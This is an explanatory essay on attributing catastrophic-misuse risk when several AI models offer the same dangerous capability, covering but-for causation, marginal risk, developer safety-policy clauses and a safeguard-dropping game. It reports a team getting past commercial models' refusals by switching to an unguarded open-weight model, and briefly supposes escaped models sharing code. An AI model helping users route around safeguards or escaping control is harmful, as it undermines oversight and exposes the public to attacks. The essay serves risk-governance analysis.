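# Overdetermined harms: attributing risk when several AI models supply the same dangerous capability

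## What is an overdetermined harm, and how does it arise with AI models?

An overdetermined harm is one for which more than one sufficient cause was present or ready, so that removing one of them would not have prevented it. The usual illustration is a firing squad. In Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online glossary of legal theory, Alice and Cynthia shoot Ben at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that Ben would have died even if she had not fired, but hardly anyone would conclude that neither of them killed him.

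Something similar happens when several companies offer AI models with the same dangerous capability. General-purpose models help people with many tasks, a few of which are harmful, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or working towards a biological weapon. Developers use safeguards to try to stop or limit harmful use. They train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict who has access, and protect its weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) from theft. Safeguards vary from company to company and are weakest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. Suppose three developers each offer a model that could supply what a particular attacker lacks. If one withdraws its model or spends heavily on safeguards, the attacker can still use the other two.

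Each developer can then say that its own model adds no risk, although the three together may add a great deal. Judging that claim requires the but-for test from law and the distinction between absolute and marginal risk from risk management.

### The but-for test

To decide whether a defendant's act caused a harm, courts ordinarily ask whether the harm would have happened without it. If it would not have, the act is a but-for cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the test is appealing because people who assign blame care whether the act made a difference to the outcome. In a 2020 employment case quoted in the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*, Justice Gorsuch described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

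A but-for cause need not be the only cause, or even the main one. The U.S. Supreme Court gave two examples in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Poison given to a man already weakened by several diseases is a but-for cause of his death as long as he would have lived without it. If the first batter in a baseball game hits a home run and his team wins 1 to 0, the win resulted from the home run, but it would be odd to say that if the team had won 5 to 2.

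The defendant, Marcus Burrage, sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user who died after a binge on several drugs. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death resulted from the drug sold. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The Court held that contributing was not enough, and reversed Burrage's conviction for a sale resulting in death.

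The test gives a strange answer for Alice and Cynthia, and the Court recognized the problem. It noted that if one person fatally stabs a victim while another, acting independently, shoots the victim in the head, the stabber will generally be liable for homicide although the victim would have died anyway. The Court called such cases rare and neither accepted nor rejected the special rule for them, since nobody had shown that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. Applying the test to each of several such actors in turn "would absolve all of them", according to a textbook on tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that the Court quoted. Legal theorists have proposed repairs, including the NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm.

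### Absolute and marginal risk

Courts apply the but-for test to harm that has already happened, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider future harm. The closest equivalent to the test for that decision is marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines absolute risk as the total amount of risk and marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to some baseline. It describes marginal risk as generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating absolute risk.

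How much risk a model adds then depends on the baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers have compared their models with human performance, with the state of the world at some earlier date, with their own previous model and with competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice to two. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this kind of baseline. It first estimates the risk with no language models in use, from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgment, and then estimates what the models add. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so a new model is assessed only on what it adds to them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management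 Framework* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind when it rates the added risk of an open model as "minimal" if the model merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The increases below are therefore in percentage points.

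### Three equal models

Take some particular catastrophe. With no capable model available, the chance of it in any year is 1%. With at least one capable model available, the chance is 10%. Three developers offer models A, B and C, which are equally capable and have no safeguards. One model is all an attacker needs, so the second and third leave the figure at 10%. (The gap is larger than it may look. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in ten years is about 10% without the models and about 65% with them.)

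Removing only A leaves attackers with B and C, so the yearly risk stays at 10% and A's contribution is zero. The same holds for B alone and for C alone. But removing all three lowers the risk from 10% to 1%, so together they contribute 9 percentage points.

The zeros and the nine are all correct, but they measure different things. Each zero compares a world with three models to a world with two, while the nine compares a world with three models to a world with none. The but-for test changes only one thing at a time, so it never makes the second comparison. Switching to a pre-AI baseline doesn't fix the total either. Against that baseline, each model alone adds 9 points, which gives a total of 27, three times what the models add together. The post-AI figures therefore add up to too little and the pre-AI figures to too much, so neither set shows each model's share of the increase.

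In this example, two of the developers could withdraw their models without reducing the risk. It would fall by the full 9 points only when the last developer withdrew its model too. A developer therefore can't reduce the risk by acting alone.

All of this assumes that the models are perfect substitutes. Real attackers may not know that a competing model would help them, or may find it hard to switch, in which case each model's contribution is no longer zero.

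### Five situations behind one phrase

"They would have done it with another model" can describe several quite different states of affairs.

The firing squad is an example of multiple sufficient causes, where two or more causes operate together and each is enough by itself. An extortion group might use A, B and C to attack the same company's network at once, and each model might break in by a different route. If any one of the break-ins would have been enough to shut the company down, then all three models contributed to the attack, but no single model was necessary for the shutdown.

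In pre-emption, by contrast, one cause produces the harm and another, which would otherwise have produced it, goes unused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins who both take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him. The other sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire, though he would have fired if she hadn't. Only her actions caused the death. In the AI version, an attacker plans the whole operation with A, and B and C are unused substitutes. They are further from the harm than the second assassin, because he had at least taken aim and they played no part in the attack.

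Sometimes only one model contributed to a harm, but nobody can tell which. *Google Reports a First* (Rowe, 2026) covered the first known case in which attackers used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which attacks through a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In a similar attack, investigators might recover only the exploit. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have a record of the session, and A, B and C would all remain candidates. The problem would be a lack of evidence about which one was the cause. Courts have sometimes handled this problem with market-share liability, under which makers of an interchangeable product pay according to their share of the market.

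In other cases the attacker needs several models together. One may be good at finding weaknesses in software and another at writing messages that trick an employee into giving the attacker access. Williams and colleagues treat this as a real possibility, since models with slightly different strengths could do more harm in combination than any one of them alone. The but-for test works here because removing either model would prevent the harm. There are also mixed cases. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines in turn, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the cancer mesothelioma. No single mine was necessary or sufficient to cause the disease.

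Finally, each model may harm different people. If three chatbots give bad medical advice to three sets of users, the injuries add up, and a fourth such chatbot would add more. No harm is overdetermined, because anyone misled by one chatbot would have been fine without it. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes marginal reasoning with a similar case, a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second, equally careless laboratory adds its own risk whatever the first one does, raising the monthly chance to almost 2%. This argument is sound for accidents, but it does not carry over to an attacker choosing among equal tools, where the second tool may add nothing.

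The table applies the figures from the three-model example to each of these patterns. In every row, the yearly risk is 10% with all three models and 1% with none.

| How the models relate | Yearly risk after removing one | Drop for each model removed alone | Sum of the three drops | Drop if all three go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 10% | 0 points | 0 points | 9 points |
| Any two are enough | 10% | 0 points | 0 points | 9 points |
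| All three are needed | 1% | 9 points | 27 points | 9 points |
| Each adds its own harm | 7% | 3 points | 9 points | 9 points |

The separate drops sum to the total only where each model adds its own harm. The top row covers three of the situations: multiple sufficient causes, pre-emption and the unidentified model. Their risk figures are the same before an attack, so they can be told apart only afterwards, by what the attacker did and what traces survive.

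Most misuse is probably a case of pre-emption or an unidentified model rather than a firing squad, because an attacker who already has a working answer from one model has little reason to get it again from another. Multiple sufficient causes require two complete causes operating on the same harm. The Supreme Court thought this rare in criminal cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactual theories calls it "relatively rare" in general. There will be exceptions, such as attackers who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one and so consult several models. Attackers do have more than one supplier to choose from, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers hostile use of both Gemini and other companies' tools. Whether a given case counts as pre-emption or as an unidentified model will often depend on practical details such as whether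 a company kept logs.

### Before the harm and after it

Much of the confusion about marginal risk comes from mixing up two questions. Before a harm occurs, a developer or regulator wants to know how much the risk changes if the company releases the model, withholds it or weakens its safeguards. After a harm occurs, victims and courts want to know who is responsible for it.

Suppose the catastrophe happens and records show that the attacker used A. A's developer could still be liable, even though A's release made no difference to the yearly risk on the figures above. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation in law, Anglo-American courts in pre-emption cases impose liability for the cause that produced the harm and not for the one it pre-empted, even though the harm would have happened anyway. The developer therefore could not escape liability just by showing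 that the attacker could have used B or C, but a court would still have to decide whether the developer was careless and whether the attacker's deliberate act broke the causal chain between the release and the catastrophe.

The answers can also differ in the other direction. If A were the only capable model in the world, its release would raise the yearly risk by 9 percentage points, but in nine years out of ten there would be no catastrophe, and so no victim with a claim.

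The questions do bear on each other. Some legal theorists, especially economists, hold that people should have to pay for the harms they cause so that they have an incentive to prevent them. On this view, the rule a court applies afterwards is partly a means of changing decisions beforehand. That matters a lot when each company takes its rivals' conduct as given. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if developers count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

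## When does a rival's model really make another one redundant?

The three-model example assumed that the models were perfect substitutes. Whether real models can replace one another this completely depends on who the attackers are, what they know, and how much better one model is than the next.

To answer it, take a model's marginal risk with all other models held fixed. For a model A with a single rival B, that is:

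marginal risk of A = risk with A and B − risk with B alone

A developer can use the same subtraction for the smaller decision of whether to relax A's safeguards, comparing the risk with relaxed safeguards to the risk with the current ones. Williams and colleagues focus on this second case because several companies' safety policies allow for it. They identify six conditions for the difference to be zero and note that there may be others.

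### What has to hold

B makes A redundant only if it is as capable as A at the specific task the attacker needs done. Overall rankings are a poor guide to this. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical analysis of decisions about releasing open weights, Commey (2026) counts an AI model as a substitute only if it is adequate for a specified capability. One model might replace another for finding software flaws but be unable to carry out a whole intrusion.

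B's safeguards also have to actually be weaker than A's. If A and B are equally capable and both reliably refuse to help with an attack, whichever developer relaxes its safeguards first becomes the only supplier. Some rivals clearly do have weaker safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI gave offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

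Attackers have to know about model B for it to make model A redundant. Williams and colleagues call this condition questionable, since information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public and an attacker may pick the best-known model. If that model is A, relaxing its safeguards helps this attacker even though B was already available and more useful.

A rival's model makes another one redundant only if users can switch between them easily. Williams and colleagues think that they usually can, but that moving from a closed model to an open-weight one might be relatively hard. The evidence is mixed. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialized AI chips), and Commey observes that people without such hardware can download the model but are far from being able to use it. Price is less of an obstacle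 when a company offers an open model as a hosted service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated the cost of a long simulated cyberattack at developers' advertised prices. It was about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

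At least one switch between models is well documented. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems. Commey recounts that the team first tried commercial models, which refused to analyze the attacker's commands because their safeguards treated the material as offensive hacking. The team then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Although these were defenders, the episode suggests that skilled attackers with similar hardware could change models just as readily, but it is weak evidence about unskilled attackers.

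Using A and B together must also bring no gain over using one alone. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold, citing a 2024 finding by Jones and colleagues that models can be more harmful in combination than any one of them alone.

The last condition is that harm does not grow with the number of people using unsafe models. It fails for bad medical advice, as in the chatbot example. Relaxing A's safeguards exposes A's users to that advice, and B's existence makes no difference to them unless they would have moved to B anyway.

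### When most attackers can switch

The conditions about knowledge and switching will usually hold for some attackers and not for others. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts in a year with A's help. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success with help from a capable model and no chance without it, so the expected number of harms is ten. If A were removed and the attackers behind 90% of these attempts could switch to B, 900 attempts would go ahead with equally good help and lead to nine expected harms, while the other 100 would fail. A's availability therefore adds one expected harm.

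If attackers make N attempts, each with a chance p of success, and a share s of the attackers can switch to a rival's model, A's marginal risk is N × p × (1 − s). That is zero only if every attacker can switch. Even if A's developer is right that nearly all of its malicious users have an alternative, its model could still add one expected harm a year. If the harm is a ransomware attack on a hospital, preventing one a year is well worth some effort.

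The result is sensitive to the other conditions too, as the following variations show.

| Assumption | Expected harms with A and B | Expected harms with B alone | Harms that depend on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can switch to an equal model | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 90% can switch to an equal model | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 90% can switch, but B gives only a 0.8% chance of success | 10 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 90% can switch, and the rest have only a 0.1% chance even with A | 9.1 | 9 | 0.1 |
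| Everyone can switch, but using both models gives a 1.2% chance | 12 | 10 | 2 |

In this example, the rival's slightly lower quality matters more than the inability of a tenth of attackers to switch, because it affects all 900 who do. The fourth row is the most favorable to A's developer, apart from perfect substitution. It is also fairly realistic, because people who can't find or run another model are probably worse than average at carrying out attacks. But the example fixes their number at 100, and there may be far more of them.

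If accidents are independent, one model doesn't make another redundant, however similar they are, as the example of the two careless laboratories showed. If each of two models has a 1% chance of causing some disaster by malfunctioning, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or 1.99%. The second model therefore adds 0.99 percentage points, and a tenth model would still add 0.91.

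The 1.99% total assumes that the two models fail independently. If both have the same flaw and would fail in the same circumstances, the total could stay close to 1%. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns of roughly this kind of correlated failure, where many applications inherit a flaw from a few open base models. However, Williams and colleagues suggest that several models that had escaped human control might exchange code or amplify one another's harmful behavior, which could push the total above 1.99%.

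### What a developer would have to verify

A developer that relies on B to justify relaxing A's safeguards has to know all this about a product it did not make. Williams and colleagues divide the task into three steps.

The developer must first establish that B has crossed the relevant capability threshold. Overestimating B is the dangerous error. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model definitely needed them. For a competitor's model, a developer may have to rely on published claims, which can be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that aren't comparable with its own.

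Next it must establish that B's safeguards are weaker. It could underestimate them, because B may keep some confidential and outsiders can't necessarily detect those by watching how the model behaves. Two companies may also use quite different techniques to the same effect. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to have no rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's. This step is easier when B is an open-weight model. AISI points out that developers cannot impose monitoring or user bans on every copy once the weights are public, so an outsider can test nearly every safeguard an attacker would face.

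The third step is to show that relaxing A's safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. The developer has to decide how large an increase counts as meaningful, which safeguards it could relax, and by how much. It then has to check whether the conditions about awareness, switching, combination and exposure hold.

Confidence falls quickly over a chain like this. If a developer is 80% sure of each step and the chances of error are independent, it should be only about 51% sure of the conclusion. The possible errors also harm different people. A developer that underestimates B keeps safeguards it might have relaxed, so it loses money and perhaps customers. If it overestimates B, the public faces the added risk. Williams and colleagues expect bias and competitive pressure to make misjudgments more likely, with companies tending to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'.

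### Measured comparisons

The best evidence on whether new models add anything comes from tests that developers and government institutes have run since 2025, and nearly all of it concerns capability.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues estimated how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make them (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained one version of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, and compared these with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. On four tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the biology version scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 and about level with o3. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. The cybersecurity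 version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already openly available. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) similarly reported that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the specially trained version.

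A developer claiming that its model adds nothing ought to test that model harder than the alternatives, and Wallace and colleagues did. They gave the rival open models no equivalent training, so the true gap was probably smaller than the measured one. But the outside tests included only one of the three open rivals, because the other two came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. The near-tie with o3 also doesn't show that gpt-oss was redundant, because the biology comparison used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. An attacker using the public version, with its safeguards on, might not have been able to get the same help.

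By the following year gpt-oss had become part of the baseline. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that its model performed no better than similar open models, including gpt-oss-120b, on chemical and biological tests. gpt-oss had counted as a possible small addition in 2025, and now it helped to show that a later model added nothing. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large step, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

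Two later comparisons reached quite different results. In July 2026 the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 against GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In November, Reflection AI compared its new open-weight model, Beam, with 12 other open models (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The table shows how far each release raised the best score among the open models tested.

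| New model | Test | Its score | Best other open model | Rise in the best open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Developing exploits for known browser flaws | 32% | 24% (GLM-5.2) | 8 points |
| Kimi K3 | Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack | Step 17 | Step 11 (GLM-5.2) | 6 steps |
| Beam | Molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | None |
| Beam | Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | None |
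| Beam | Virology | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | None |
| Beam | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 60.7% (GLM-5.2) | 0.3 points |

Kimi K3 was not redundant among open models. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, although the simulation had no active defenders. Its added risk relative to closed models is harder to judge. The most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, but the institutes tested them with their safeguards switched off, and the public versions have them on. How much Kimi K3 added therefore depends on how well those safeguards work against real attackers, which the scores don't measure. A jump of this size was also not typical of Moonshot's releases. CAISI had found Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, only a modest improvement on the earlier DeepSeek V3.1.

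Beam looks much closer to redundant. It ranked from first to eleventh of the 13 models on the biology capability tests, and its one first place was by a margin too small to mean much. In cybersecurity, Reflection AI reported that Beam did better than other Western open models and worse than the leading open ones. It also acknowledged that it had not tuned the software Beam acted through for cybersecurity, and that better software could raise the scores materially, so Beam may be less redundant than these scores suggest.

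Tests of this kind measure what a model can do by itself. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes human uplift trials, which compare people who have access to a model with people who don't, as the method that directly measures marginal uplift. Reflection AI ran a small trial that was more relevant to redundancy because it compared two models with each other. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant. The median was zero in both groups, and one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

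Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but ten people per model is too few to support that conclusion. If a model enabled one novice in twenty to produce a workable plan, no one in a group of ten would succeed about 60% of the time. Even rare successes matter a great deal when the harm is a pandemic.

None of these studies measured how many attackers would change models. Commey lists several unmeasured quantities, including how long sophisticated attackers need to obtain an adequate substitute and how much harm comes from people who would attack only if a model were freely available. In the example of the 1,000 attempts, capability tests help show whether B's chance of success is as high as A's, but there is no good estimate of the share who could switch, which is 90% in the example.

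### The effect of being first

A rival that does not yet exist can't make a model redundant. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1% without a capable model and 10% with one. If model A comes out in January and an equal model B follows in July, A raises that year's risk by about 4.5 percentage points, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the year. From July, A's marginal risk is zero. B's is zero from its release, but only because A is already available.

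Researchers have estimated how long closed models keep their lead over open ones in cybersecurity. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it matched a model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a later model from the company that made GLM-5.2.

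These gaps matter for closed models because the open model that catches up usually has weaker safeguards. If a leading developer had released its model without safeguards while its closed competitors kept theirs, that model would have been the only unguarded source of that level of capability for four to seven months. On the figures above, that would add 3 to about 5 percentage points to the year's risk.

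Open models could take longer to catch up next time. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether they will match the unusually large jumps in cyber capability it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed one run in ten, while the best closed models completed six or seven.

An attacker's wait for a substitute can also differ from the gap between release dates. In Commey's model, each kind of attacker finds a substitute at a constant average rate, λ per year, so the chance of not having found one after t years is e^(−λt). If q is the full boost that an AI model gives, releasing it adds q × e^(−λt) to that attacker's expected capability at time t. For sophisticated attackers, the paper uses an illustrative rate of 0.95, or an average wait of just over a year. Release then adds about 39% of the full boost after one year and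 15% after two. Opportunistic attackers, who make little effort to find a substitute, have a rate close to zero, so release adds almost the entire boost for them even after several years. The same AI model can therefore be nearly redundant for a foreign intelligence service but not at all redundant for someone who would never have looked for another.

Holding all other models fixed can also understate the first supplier's contribution. Commey's list of ways to get a substitute includes stealing a model's weights and distillation (training a new model on an existing one's outputs). If B's makers needed A to build B, or to build it so soon, then subtracting A while leaving B in place misses that part of A's effect.

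Being first has more lasting consequences when the model is open-weight. The developer of a closed model can restore its safeguards or withdraw it, but as AISI notes, copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation whatever its developer later decides. Every developer of an equally capable model can then argue that those copies already supply the capability.

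## Can every developer say that its own model adds nothing?

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published a safety framework, a document setting out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities require. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Any one of these companies might be right that its own model adds little, but a problem arises when several of them reason this way at once.

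### Three clauses from 2025

Meta's framework of February 2025 came closest to the but-for test. A model met the framework's "critical" threshold only if a specified catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If A, B and C are equally capable, none meets this condition, because attackers could carry out the scenario with either of the other two. A model's status also changes as others are released. If A comes out alone in January, it can be critical until B comes out in July, even though the yearly risk is still 10% after that.

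The threshold also depends on whether a scenario happens at all, not on how often. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, attackers cause ten expected harms a year with A available and nine without it. The scenario occurs either way, so A falls below the threshold even though one expected harm a year depends on it. Meta may apply its definition less literally. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how the company puts the definition into practice.

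OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival had a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to "rigorously confirm" that this was the case and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also had to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back that up.

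This test catches some cases that Meta's threshold misses, since OpenAI could treat one extra harm a year as a meaningful increase. But once one developer drops its safeguards, each of the others can pass the test. The promise to stay more protective than the rival does little to prevent this. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of harmful requests and the rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could keep its promise with safeguards that stopped 21%. If every developer adopted this rule, the others could weaken their safeguards nearly to the level of the least careful developer's, but no further.

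Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a looser clause. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI had to establish that the increase was small, whereas Anthropic presented this as a consequence of what the rival had done. That consequence follows only if, among other conditions, attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. The 2023 version of the clause was narrower. Anthropic reserved this option for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and promised to consult governments first.

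### A game among three developers

Suppose A, B and C all have safeguards good enough to keep the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1%. If any one developer drops its safeguards, attackers move to its model and the risk rises to 10%. Safeguards cost each developer $100 million a year. Each developer also cares about the catastrophe, for legal, commercial or moral reasons, and counts every added percentage point of risk as a loss of $20 million, so the 9-point increase counts as a loss of $180 million. The table shows A's choice.

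| What B and C do | Yearly risk if A keeps its safeguards | Yearly risk if A drops them | Cost to A of keeping them | Cost to A of dropping them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep theirs | 1% | 10% | $100 million | $180 million |
| One of them drops its own | 10% | 10% | $280 million | $180 million |
| Both drop theirs | 10% | 10% | $280 million | $180 million |

A does best to keep its safeguards if both rivals keep theirs, and to drop them otherwise. The same is true of B and C, so the game has two stable outcomes. Either all three keep their safeguards at a cost of $100 million each, or all three drop them and each loses $180 million. All three prefer the outcome with safeguards, but once they have all dropped their safeguards, no developer can restore that outcome alone, and each can truthfully say that its own lack of safeguards adds nothing.

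The developers who follow the first defector make things worse even though they add nothing to the risk. If only A has dropped its safeguards, A can bring the risk back down to 1% by restoring them. Once B has dropped its safeguards too, A can no longer do this by restoring its own.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. It turns into a prisoner's dilemma if dropping safeguards wins customers. Suppose a developer gains $100 million in business if it is the only one to drop them. Its net loss is then $80 million, less than the $100 million it would spend on safeguards, so it drops them even if it is certain that its rivals will keep theirs. All three reason this way, so none gains customers and each loses $180 million. Good information about rivals' safeguards may be enough to keep everyone careful in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

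It is hard to tell which game real developers are playing. Williams and colleagues suspect that competitive disadvantage is a reason for relaxing safeguards, though none of the frameworks they reviewed gave it as one. They also note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, which would make developers less tempted to drop safeguards. The public would bear most of the loss but makes no decision in this game.

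Williams and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom" in which one defector causes everyone's standards to fall rapidly. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison holds for AI accidents, which add up across chatbots as they do across airlines, but it fails for attackers who can pick the least guarded of several equally capable models.

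### Rivals that have released and rivals that might

The table assumes that A knows what B and C have done. If all three choose at the same time, A's choice depends on what it expects B and C to do. On the same figures, and ignoring any gain in customers, A should keep its safeguards only if the chance that both rivals will keep theirs is more than 5 in 9, or about 56%. If the two decide independently, A has to be about 75% sure that each will keep its safeguards. With nine rivals, it would have to be about 94% sure of each, because A's safeguards are useless if even one rival drops its own.

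These expectations can be self-fulfilling. Suppose each of three developers thinks each of its two rivals is 70% likely to keep its safeguards. The chance that both will is 49%, so it drops its own. All three do the same, as each feared the others would. If they had put the figure at 80%, with the same models and the same attackers, the chance would have been 64% and all three would have kept their safeguards.

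A developer that drops its safeguards because it expects a rival's release also adds risk until that release happens. Suppose A drops its safeguards in January because it is 80% sure that B will release an equal, unguarded model in July. For the first half of the year, A is the only unguarded supplier and adds 4.5 percentage points to the year's risk. For the second half, there is a 20% chance that B has not appeared, which adds another 0.9 points on average. A's decision therefore adds 5.4 of the possible 9 points, although its forecast was reasonable. If A had waited until July to see what B did, it would have added nothing in the first half of the year, and nothing afterwards if B did release.

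That calculation favors A's developer because it treats the decision of B's developer as independent. B's developer may release without safeguards partly because A's developer already has. Afterwards, A's developer can point to B's model as evidence that the capability was bound to spread.

OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's on this point because it required confirmation that the rival had already acted. However, it also covered systems that a rival had developed but not released. Attackers can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it or an insider helps them, so it is not yet a substitute for another model. Anthropic's clause could also have triggered OpenAI's. Anthropic could have relaxed its safeguards because a third company was about to cross a threshold, and OpenAI could then have cited Anthropic's model as its confirmed case, even if the third company had never released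 anything.

### Small increases that add up

In the race to the bottom, the first defector causes the whole increase in risk and the others add nothing. Standards can also erode in many small steps, each of which adds a little risk. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" and report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep".

Suppose each of the three developers relaxes its safeguards slightly twice a year, and each change adds half a percentage point to the yearly risk. If the developers consider any increase under one point too small to matter, they will accept every change, yet the risk will rise from 1% to 4% in the first year and to 7% in the second. Each developer compares its latest change with a baseline that already includes all the earlier ones. Similarly, gpt-oss went from a possible small addition to part of the baseline within a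 year.

None of this harm is overdetermined, because each step adds to the risk and a developer could prevent that part of the increase by not taking the step. The mistake is to judge each step separately against a moving baseline. Comparing the current risk with a fixed starting point would show the 6-point rise, but not who was responsible for which part of it.

### Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now treats the matter as a collective action problem. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Whatever others do, the company will keep at least its present protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Stronger security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model's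 weights now appears only among the industry-wide recommendations.

Anthropic also makes some commitments that depend on its competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case of their own, it will delay as needed to match their safeguards. This closely follows the best strategy in the table, in which a developer in A's position takes care when it is the only supplier or when both rivals are careful. Neither commitment to delay applies if B is careful and C is not.

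Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting position. Under the old policy it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two approaches might lead to much the same decisions. They differ when nobody is sure what C is doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It is now free to proceed under uncertainty that used to favor keeping the safeguards, though it adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

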